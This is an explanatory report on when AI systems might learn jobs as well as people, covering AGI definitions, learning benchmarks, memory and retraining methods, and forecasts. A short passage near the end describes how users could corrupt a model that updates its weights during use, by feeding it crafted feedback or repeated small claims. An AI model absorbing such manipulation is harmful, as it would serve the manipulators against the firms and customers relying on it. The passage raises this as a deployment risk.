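# When AI May Learn as Well as People, and What That Would Do to Hiring, Training, Prices and Competition

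## What a human-level learning system would be

A human-level learner is an AI that can pick up a new job from experience about as quickly and reliably as a capable person. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever when there would be such a system, one that can "learn as well as a human" and become superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered "I think like 5 to 20" years, which means between late 2030 and late 2045, and gave no probabilities. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped set off the deep-learning boom. He also co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

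Sutskever imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great and eager student who knows very little and is sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Release would begin a period of trial and error. When Patel suggested that such a system would enter the world the way a worker joins an organization, Sutskever said "Exactly." The word "superintelligent" is a little odd for something that cannot yet do any useful work, but Sutskever accepts it for a mind that can learn every job, so it refers to the capacity to learn rather than the skills the system starts with. He also asks how much the system should learn before release, but does not settle the question.

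### Two meanings of AGI

Sutskever thinks two terms led the field away from aiming for a system that learns as people do. The first is AGI, artificial general intelligence. He says it caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", programs that could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else. People wanted an AI that could do everything. The second is pre-training, the stage in which a developer fits a language model to an enormous amount of text. More pre-training made models better at nearly everything at once. Together, the two terms suggested that a general intelligence would be complete when training ended. He said this "overshot the target", because by this standard "a human being is not an AGI". A person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and relies on continual learning, which means learning from experience without losing earlier skills.

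Whether a human counts as an AGI depends on the definition. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, describes two in a statement for *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues. In the 2000s the term meant a machine that could learn new tasks, carry knowledge from one domain to another and adapt to novel situations. By the 2020s it meant autonomous systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Ordinary adults meet the older definition, but nobody meets the newer one because no single person can do most of the jobs in an economy. Sutskever's complaint therefore applies to the newer definition, and the system he wants to build is close to the older one. Kanan expects the field to drop the term and use separate names for economic automation and human-like cognition.

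ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine reasoning, sides with the older meaning. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It calls automating most valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at almost anything, and that skill is then little evidence of the system's ability to generalize. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, formally defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to its priors (what it knew beforehand), its experience (how much new, relevant information it received) and the difficulty of generalizing from that experience to the task. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent.

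A system can meet one definition of AGI and fail the other. Suppose a developer wants to automate insurance claims, then bookkeeping, then contract review, and eventually most of the occupations in an economy. For each one, it builds a set of automatically graded practice tasks and trains a model on millions of attempts. After some years the model does most economically valuable work as well as people do, which makes it AGI by the newer, economic definition. Then an insurer introduces a new kind of policy. An experienced claims handler reads the terms, works through a few dozen claims, gets some wrong and can handle them well by the end of the month. The model keeps making the same mistakes until the developer builds a practice set for the new policy and trains it again. By ARC Prize's definition, the model was never AGI. Sutskever's 15-year-old is the reverse case, because it would fail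 the economic definition on the day of release.

The gap does not necessarily close by itself as jobs change. A system that cannot learn would not keep doing most valuable work for long if left alone, but a developer that retrains it centrally, often and cheaply enough, could keep it up to date without the model ever learning efficiently. Sutskever said he hears that all the AI companies already have teams that produce new training environments to add to the mix.

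Two people who forecast "AGI" for 2030 and for 2045 may only be defining the term differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review eight definitions in circulation. Only one of them, AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, explicitly requires the ability to learn new skills. They also distinguish the date a capability first exists from the later dates when it spreads into ordinary use and begins to change society. Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues add that even people with the same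 background, employer and evidence often give very different timelines.

### Learning on the job, in people and in models

The technical terms are easiest to follow through an example, such as a woman starting at an insurer's claims desk. She brings her schooling and some general competence, but at first she costs the firm more than she produces because somebody has to explain everything to her. Patel guessed that new people at a research company like SSI take about six months to produce more than they cost.

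A language model also starts work already trained. It is a neural network, a web of simple units in which every connection has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. The weights hold everything the model has learned in training. Running the finished model to do work is called inference, and in most deployed models inference leaves the weights unchanged, as if an employee at the claims desk had a brain that stopped changing the evening before she started. Fellous and colleagues observe that language models have only these two time scales, a long and expensive pre-training and a fast inference, while animals learn over seconds, hours and years.

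Schooling is only loosely comparable to pre-training, and Sutskever doubts that pre-training has any human counterpart. He said that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

An employee with a frozen brain could still follow the claims handbook and last week's cases if they were open on her desk, perhaps very well. A model does the same with in-context learning, adapting to information in its current input while its weights stay fixed. The limitation, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), is that the new material sits in a separate window of text that vanishes when the conversation ends. If the employee's desk were cleared overnight, she would begin the second morning where she began the first. The firm can save her notes and give them back each day, which helps, but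 reading notes about a job is a poor substitute for being practised at it.

An employee learns continually. If she learns to handle motor claims in March and flood claims in April, she can do both in May. Neural networks have trouble retaining earlier skills in this way. If a developer continues training a network on flood claims alone, each adjustment changes weights that its skill at motor claims also depends on, and nothing in the flood examples restores them. The older skill decays, sometimes badly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fellous and colleagues write that attempts to give language models continual learning degrade their initial training, whereas people consolidate new memories during sleep with very little interference to old ones.

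People also need remarkably little experience to reach a given level of skill, a trait called sample efficiency. A common example, which Sutskever credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is the teenager who can drive after ten hours of practice. Sutskever thinks driving may somewhat overstate how well people learn, since evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to work on vision and movement. He recalls that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. He considers mathematics and programming better evidence, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concludes that humans may simply have a better method of learning. This is an inference from everyday observation, and he declined to say in public what he thinks the method is.

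The new employee learns much of the job without being graded. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a common way to train models on tasks, the model's weights are adjusted only after it has finished and the result has been scored. A claims handler who promises a customer the wrong thing, by contrast, often notices mid-sentence. Sutskever compares this sense to a value function, which in machine learning estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Patel raised a similar puzzle about mentoring, in which junior researchers absorb a senior colleague's way of thinking from conversation and from reading code, without anyone designing a score for it.

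A model can have sample efficiency without continual learning, or the reverse. It may copy a filing convention from three examples, then lose it when the conversation closes. Another model may keep up with the job because its developer retrains it every night, but need millions of logged cases to do so. An employer who hires a person gets both abilities.

### Three tests

A human-level learner would have to match capable people on speed of learning, retention, and transfer to unfamiliar cases.

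To measure learning speed, one could give the system and a group of able newcomers the same job, handbook and supervisor, and count how many cases each needs before their work can go out unchecked. The job has to be new to all of them. In a talk that AI Engineer (2025) summarizes, Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, objected to the game Pokémon as a test of learning because material about it was already in the model's training data, so the model could play well from recall. Chollet's definition counts a system's prior knowledge against it, so a model that had read an immense amount beforehand might rate as a mediocre learner even if it mastered the claims desk in a week. It would still be useful to the insurer, because for economic purposes the experience that matters is the part the employer pays for.

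Testing retention requires a longer trial. Evaluators would teach the system to handle motor claims, measure its work, give it other duties for several months, and then measure its work on motor claims again. This detects both knowledge that is lost when a conversation ends and skills that later training overwrites. People forget too, so the system only has to retain as much as they do. It may use notes if the human group may also use them.

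Sutskever cares most about transfer. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems and memorizes the techniques. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel picked the second. Sutskever agreed, and said current models are like the first student, only more so. It might not be possible to tell the two apart from contest results alone, so a test of transfer has to use problems of a different kind, ideally ones that, in ARC Prize's terms, the system's developers did not anticipate. Sutskever also gave an example of failure from everyday coding in 2025. A user asks a model to fix a bug, the model introduces a second one, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

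Kanan's statement mentions another kind, forward transfer, in which earlier learning makes later learning quicker. Someone who has handled motor claims for a year should need less practice to become good at flood claims than a newcomer would. A system that took as long to learn its tenth job as its first would not be learning the way people do, however well it eventually performed.

In August 2026 Globes reported that SSI was about to release a model whose weights update in real time as it reads a document. The story relied on an investor's remark about the launch and on unnamed experts' guesses about the technology, and no report of a release has followed. Updating weights during use would remove one obstacle to human-level learning, but the model might still need many examples, forget what it learned, or fail to apply it to cases nobody foresaw.

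Learning ability matters commercially because learning is a large part of what a job costs. An employer pays a newcomer for months before her work covers her wage, and loses much of that investment if she leaves. The investment would be safer in a system that learned as fast and never resigned. Trainees do beginners' tasks to gain experience, and a learning system would need those tasks for the same reason. A new copy of the system and one with two years' experience at an insurer's claims desk would be different products, and it is not obvious how the seller should price either. The insurer's rivals will want to know whether what the system learned stays with the insurer, since the dispute over who would profit depends partly on the answer.

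## How current systems learn after deployment, and where they fall short

The best AI systems of late 2026 can learn a short, unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people, but they do much worse on a series of related work assignments. Their weights almost always stay frozen throughout, and what they learn is text that a surrounding program, which researchers call the harness, saves and shows them again. The harness also carries out the model's actions, and it can affect the results as much as the choice of model does.

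### Learning an unfamiliar game

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*), and has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline.

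At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores then rose sharply, partly because developers let the models retain more of their earlier reasoning. OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and shorten the record when it grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

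Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanism as a small program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this method, two Claude models scored about 99% on the public games with no change to their weights. That score is somewhat inflated, because the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games in September. It needed fewer moves than a typical human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that ARC Prize released on December 4. The table shows how much the scores depend on what the harness lets a model carry forward.

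| Model | Keeps only the notes it chose to write | Keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The models in the left-hand column lose their earlier reasoning during the game, much as the insurance employee loses what was on the desk overnight. They can write notes, but the notes leave out information they later need. Losing the reasoning lowers scores more when a model uses less reasoning effort. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with notes alone and 98.4% with its reasoning preserved.

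On this kind of task, the gap in learning speed between AI and people has closed. Counting actions is a fair measure, since employers also care how many claims a new hire gets wrong before learning the job. But a game is fairly short, everything relevant to it fits into the model's input, and the model doesn't need to remember what it learned the next month. The public games may also have helped developers prepare their models for this type of puzzle, though not for the specific games the developers hadn't seen.

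### Getting better with practice

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents improve when they play the same game repeatedly. An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions and observing the results. The researchers wrote 20 text games whose rules contradict common sense, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering similar games from its training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. Each agent played a game five or ten times with its weights fixed, carrying over whatever its harness (the software around the model) had saved. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game.

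The average student's best score was 43.6 on a normalized scale, and 30 of the 31 agent configurations beat that. The highest agent score was 81.8, for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The best student on each game scored 84.3 on average. That comparison favors people, because it puts one agent against up to 20 different winners. But the students were not allowed to write code, and some agents did very well by writing programs to work out the hidden rules.

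High scores are weak evidence of learning, because Claude Opus 5 reached 53.4, better than the average student, even when the researchers wiped its memory between attempts. The improvement from early attempts to late ones is more informative. Without memory, Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points. In Claude Code, with its memory intact, it rose by 27.1, compared with 10.4 for the average student and 21.6 for the best students. By this measure, a good agent in a good harness learns a new game faster than a typical student.

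The agents were worse than people at abandoning a method that half worked. People varied their actions more from one attempt to the next. After a bad attempt, they set a new personal record on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, although the human figure comes from only 39 setbacks. One agent that was combining ingredients to make gems failed a few times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept making the low-value ones.

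Some agents also had trouble applying what they had learned to new situations. In half the games, the characters or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when nothing changed, but by only 2.23 when these surface details did. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. In a game about pleasing a succession of bosses, Opus 5 worked out that the objects on a boss's desk revealed what that boss liked, so it could usually act correctly straight away. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored less than half as much. Weaker systems sometimes ordered the third dish from a new menu because the third dish on an earlier menu had been a success.

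### A series of real assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on work that is more like a job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same role, and an agent has to pass one assignment to see the next. In one task, a chip team is using an old version of a processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes matter to the team, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, gets them through a security review, and writes up the defects for customers. Each step draws on the earlier ones. The agent keeps its notes and skills from one task to the next, but its weights don't change.

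The best of 17 configurations, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one try at each, and 47.7% when it got a second try after feedback naming the general area of the failure. It finished 28 of the 120 ladders. The median configuration passed the first assignment on 62.5% of the ladders and finished 8.3% of them.

Much of this decline comes from the rules rather than a failure to learn. An agent fails an assignment if it misses a single item on a checklist that averages about 27 items, and it then also fails every assignment above that one on the ladder. Counting only the assignments it reached, Claude Opus 5 passed 86% of the first ones on its two-try run, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% at the next four levels. These rates neither fall nor rise steadily. It's difficult to say whether experience helped, because the later assignments have longer checklists and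 are supposed to be harder, and the agent reached them only on ladders that suited it.

A fairer test would run the same agent twice, once with its accumulated notes and once with its memory reset before every ladder. The benchmark paper describes that comparison but reports no results from it, and its main results include no human score. The newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, weren't tested. The study does show that in autumn 2026 an employer couldn't give a strong agent a series of connected professional assignments and expect it to complete them alone.

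Changing the harness had a large effect here too. With feedback, the six models that ran in both harnesses averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw.

### Consistency

A human-level learner has to pick up a job reliably as well as quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get wrong questions that people find easy. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers estimated that the same five models would be right on all 16 tries, four on each variant, an average of 85.8% of the time.

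Individual human raters, working without a calculator, got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models did better on a single try. The researchers didn't test people on repeated tries, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. The choice of questions also skews both sides of the comparison a bit, because the team kept only those that at least three out of four people could answer and that some earlier model had got wrong.

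The mistakes cluster on particular questions. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time, but the actual figure is much higher. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text. A new employee who kept misreading the same kind of photograph would usually stop after her supervisor pointed it out. The exam gave no feedback, so it can't show whether a model would do the same, but it does show that there are consistent mistakes for a learner to correct.

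### How much a child hears and a model reads

People often express the gap as a difference in data. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence. Alibaba trained Qwen3, its main 2025 model family, on 36 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. That is well over 200,000 times as much language as the child encounters.

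The ratio leaves out most of what the child took in. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and received about 10^15 bytes through the optic nerves, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models at the time. Much of this visual data is repetitive, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next, and blind children learn to talk well without it. But a child also touches things, drops them and gets answers to her own questions, and text records these experiences poorly.

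The comparison also leaves out evolution, which gave the child a head start that a network doesn't get. It is hard to say how many words that head start is worth. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify the connections in an adult brain, so it can't have given the child the equivalent of a trained model. But it could easily have supplied a good learning method, which is roughly what Sutskever suspects.

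The comparison matters little to an employer. The developer pays for the 36 trillion tokens once and spreads the cost over every user. The employer pays for the claims that the system mishandles while it's learning the job. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the system can learn with few mistakes when everything it needs to remember fits in its context window. It's harder to know what to do when that information doesn't fit.

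### Notes, memory files and long context

*Continual Learning Exam* has a compact way of writing down what any learning system does:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the harness stores outside them, and e for new experience. U is the procedure that updates θ and s to θ′ and s′. In nearly every commercial product θ′ equals θ, so all the learning happens in s.

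Suppose a model has spent the day handling motor claims. The model or its harness uses the record of the claims, the model's actions and any corrections to write a summary or add lines to a file. The next morning, the harness selects the parts that seem relevant and puts them into the model's input before the first claim. These notes are ordinary text that a supervisor can read, correct or delete.

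The big labs all sell products that give a model saved notes or instructions to read. Claude and ChatGPT condense past conversations into a profile of the user and insert it when a new conversation starts. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions at the beginning of each session, and a developer can add to the file whenever the agent gets something wrong. Anthropic's "skills" are folders of instructions and resources that an agent opens when a task calls for them. When a long session fills up the model's input, the software running the model compresses hours of work into a few thousand tokens so the session can continue. Several models can now take in a million tokens or more at once, the length of about a dozen novels, so sessions can run longer before anything has to be cut.

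The weak point is deciding what to write down. In the gem-making game, one method rewrites an agent's instructions after every attempt. When one combination failed, the method added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked, and the agent followed that rule from then on. Li and colleagues found that with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, keeping the full record of earlier attempts worked better than four methods of distilling it into lessons, because the agent could go back to the evidence and revise its conclusions. With Claude Opus 5, however, two of the distilling methods reached higher best scores than the full record did.

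Full records are also expensive because the model has to read them repeatedly. With Opus 5, keeping the full record cost $3.09 per attempt, while writing short reflections, one of the two methods that scored better, cost $0.79. A possible compromise is to keep the full record but let the model search it. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the ARC Prize paper award with such a system, in which the model writes code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

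Some of what an employee learns is hard to put into notes. After a year she knows which garages inflate their estimates and when a customer is about to lose patience, but she may never have put either into words. A memory file can hold only what someone thought to write down, and the harness has to retrieve it at the right moment. One of the main disagreements behind the forecasts is whether bigger memories and better retrieval will be enough despite these limits.

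### Periodic retraining

A developer can also train the model on a large set of logged sessions, ideally with some sign of which ones went well. The developer filters the sessions, continues training a copy of the model on them, tests the copy and releases it as the next version. The deployed model's weights change only with each release, and for all users at once.

The usual way to guard against catastrophic forgetting is to mix old training examples in with the new. If a tenth of the examples are still about motor claims, the network can't get much worse at handling them while it learns about floods. This works reasonably well and is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but the developer has to keep the old data and guess which skills the network might lose.

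A cheaper variant is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. One layer of a model may contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two much smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and trains only the 65,536 numbers in those two. According to Transformer, a complete set of corrections takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video, and Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. A firm can have its own set of corrections and remove it if something goes wrong.

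A small correction can hold only a modest change. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, and it would take an unwieldy number of notes to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. General retraining, by contrast, is too broad for a particular customer. If one insurer pays for rental cars and its rival doesn't, a developer that trains a single model on both firms' records will teach it contradictory rules, and neither firm wants the other to have its records. Retraining is also too slow for an insurer that changes its policy terms on Monday and needs the system to apply them on Tuesday.

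### Updating the weights during use

The more radical approach is to let the model's weights change while it is in use, which researchers call test-time training. For example, Google's Titans design, published at the end of 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model. The larger model stays frozen while the memory network keeps learning as it processes input.

The memory works by association. For each piece of text, the system produces a key k, something like a question, and a value v, the answer that should go with it. The memory M tries to produce v when it receives k. Its error is the squared distance between M(k) and v, and the gradient g of that error shows which way to adjust the memory's weights to make the error smaller. Titans then updates them in two steps:

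S_new = η·S_old − λ·g

M_new = (1 − α)·M_old + S_new

λ sets how strongly the memory reacts to an error. S is a running total of recent corrections, and η controls how long the effect of a surprise lasts, so a surprising sentence also makes the system give more weight to the next few. α makes old contents fade a little at each step to leave room for new ones. During its original training, the system learns to set λ, η and α according to the text it's processing.

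This kind of memory changes most when a fact is new and less each time the fact recurs, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the right answer is 1, λ is 0.1, and there is no fading or carry-over. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, so the weight rises by 0.2, to 0.2. When the same fact appears again, the gradient is −1.6, so the weight rises by 0.16, to 0.36.

Google tested Titans on questions that require combining facts scattered through a very long text. After some training on the task, it answered more than 90% correctly in texts of a million tokens. In November 2025 the same researchers published Nested Learning, a framework in which parts of a network update at different speeds, so that the fast parts take in new information while the slow parts keep what the network has already learned. They used it to teach a model two rare languages, Manchu and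 Kalamang, one after the other. The version with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of its ability in the first language once the second was introduced, while a model that relied on its input alone lost most of it.

Another approach is to have the model write its own study materials. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT described such a system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it. A program then trains the model's weights on the list and tests the model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. If the answers are good, the model gets a reward for the list, and over many rounds it learns to write more useful ones.

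A model trained directly on the passages answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. After two rounds of learning to write its own study materials, it reached 47.0%, slightly better than when it studied notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. It still missed more than half of the questions, which are easy for anyone who has the passage open. When it studied one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse. Currently, putting a page into a model's input gives the model nearly perfect access to it for as long as it stays there. Training the page into the weights lasts longer, but it's much less accurate and can make the model worse at something else.

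It is also unclear how much of this will work in large models. The biggest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the models in the Nested Learning work were of similar size, while Transformer cites an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made the model forget a bit less. He pointed out that people still had to give it neatly prepared data. A system that learned as people do would have to collect its own examples, identify the problem it was facing and work out what to change. Ali Behrouz, who led the work at Google, said his results might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it.

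### New learning algorithms

All these methods use backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusting it. Some researchers think backpropagation is the source of the problem. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which is separate from forgetting what they have already learned.

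Researchers gave a network a long series of simple tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. On an early task it got about 89% right. By the 2,000th it got about 77%, no better than a much simpler system with no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had become worse at learning. Many of its units had stopped responding to anything, others had become near copies of each other, and its weights had grown so large that small corrections made little difference.

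The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to the normal training procedure. The program keeps a running score for each unit based on how active it is and how strongly it affects the units after it. It periodically replaces a few of the lowest-scoring units, giving the new ones random input weights and setting their output weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network's current behaviour. It leaves new units in place until they've had time to become useful. With this change, the networks kept learning through thousands of tasks without the decline.

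The network learns from a stream of examples, and any part of it can change at any time, with no separate training period. This is closer to how an animal learns than the previous approaches are. But a network that stays able to learn can still forget, and the program may well recycle a unit that the network needs only once a year. A claims system, for example, might lose its knowledge of hurricane damage during a quiet spring. The experiments also used small networks, on pictures and simulated walking robots. It isn't known whether the method would help a large language model, which starts with an enormous amount of knowledge that its owner wants to keep.

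### Why learning weights are hard to sell

Even if one of these methods worked well, a company would hesitate to put it into a product. The first objection is forgetting. A model that changes with every conversation may get better at one thing and worse at another without anyone noticing, and a customer that has tested it on its own claims needs it to behave the same way next week. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi making this point about safety. If a model keeps learning after release, its developer's earlier tests may no longer be valid.

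Users can also teach the model the wrong things. Transformer notes that if a model updated itself after each piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones could eventually wear away its original training. At the claims desk, a repair shop that found out which phrases led to quick approvals could send in hundreds of small claims and teach the system to accept them as normal. A supervisor can find and delete a bad line in a memory file, but there's no comparable way to remove what the repair shop taught the model from its weights.

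Training one set of weights on every customer's data also creates privacy problems, because something the model learned from one insurer could turn up in an answer to another. If a person asks a company to erase her data, it can usually delete her record from a database, but it is hard to guarantee that a network trained on that record no longer retains the information.

Giving every customer separate weights would contain most of these problems, but it would be expensive. A large model is affordable because thousands of users share it. The computer loads the weights from memory once and uses them to answer many requests together. Separate weights would remove that saving. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a terabyte of fast, expensive memory, so separate copies for 10,000 customers would need 10,000 terabytes. Storing each customer's changes in a 200-megabyte add-on would take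 only two terabytes, plus the shared model. Sellers would therefore prefer small add-ons, but these have trouble holding a whole new skill. Titans has a similar problem, because each user's memory network changes differently and the computer can no longer process them all as one batch.

Notes and long context avoid nearly all of these problems. Every customer gets the same weights, so the seller can test them once, and each customer's knowledge sits in files that only that customer's system reads. This is probably a large part of why the labs have put so much work into memory products, even though many of their researchers think learning in the weights would be better.

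Safe Superintelligence has shown the public nothing that would change this assessment. It announced a partnership with Nvidia in July 2026 but, despite the August rumours, had not released a model by mid-November. If Sutskever does have a better learning method, outsiders cannot test it. For now, the public evidence on learning by updating a model's weights comes mainly from Google and universities, using models hundreds of times smaller than the ones people pay to use.

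## Forecasts of when human-level learners will arrive

Few people have forecast when a human-level learner will arrive, and their dates range from 2026 to 2045. Most forecasters of advanced AI instead predict when AGI will arrive or when some kind of work will be automated. Either could happen without a model that learns a job the way a new employee does.

Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years is about learning, as are those of his interviewer, Patel; Christopher Kanan, the computer scientist who expects his field to drop the term AGI; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The table lists the forecasts about learning first, then some prominent ones about AGI and work. "Implied" means that the forecaster's definition of the event includes learning among other abilities.

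| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast | About learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a human | Late 2030 to late 2045 | Yes |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 | Yes |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level learning on the job | Late 2030 to late 2035 | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Flexible learning during use | 50% by end of 2028 | Yes |
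| Some AI lab staff | Late 2025 | Continual learning solved | 2026 | Yes |
| Kanan | Published 2026 | First genuinely human-like AI, not a language model | By the mid-2030s | Yes, with other abilities |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Implied |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Implied |
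| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 50% by 2028 | No |
| Two Anthropic researchers | 2025 | Reliable computer use, such as doing a user's taxes | End of 2026 | No |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 | No |
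| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | No |

### Individual judgement

Patel (2025) gave the most concrete description of a human-level learner. He imagined hiring an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would by then. The same system would also have to be able to learn any other white-collar job. He gave even odds of this by 2032. Spending perhaps a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his podcast had made him less optimistic about the next few years. But GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, had come out only seven years earlier, and another seven years seemed to him long enough for somebody to find a way.

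In the same essay, he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his company's taxes, including chasing people for missing invoices. So one person, looking at the same evidence, expected human-level learning to arrive four years later than AI that could do a fairly demanding piece of office work. Someone who mistakes a forecast about work for a forecast about learning could be wrong by at least that much.

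Kokotajlo replied that he more or less agreed about the taxes but disagreed about learning. He thought human-level learning had a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to take over AI research and produce such inventions sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning efficiently on the job. His median date for when "things go crazy" was about 2032, but that isn't a forecast of when AI will learn as well as people.

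In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that the labs were buying practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years, a range that includes his earlier date of 2032.

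Kanan forecasts human-like AI in the mid-2030s, in a personal statement published in Fellous and colleagues' volume. He thinks such AI needs to learn continually by default, simulate outcomes internally and have some form of embodiment. A system that could learn jobs but lacked the other features might arrive sooner. Kanan doesn't explain in his one-page statement how he chose the decade.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his AGI forecast considerably in ten months. He told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested 2030 or possibly sooner, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that it was two to three years away. The near end of his range thus moved from late 2030 to late 2028, and the far end from late 2035 to late 2029.

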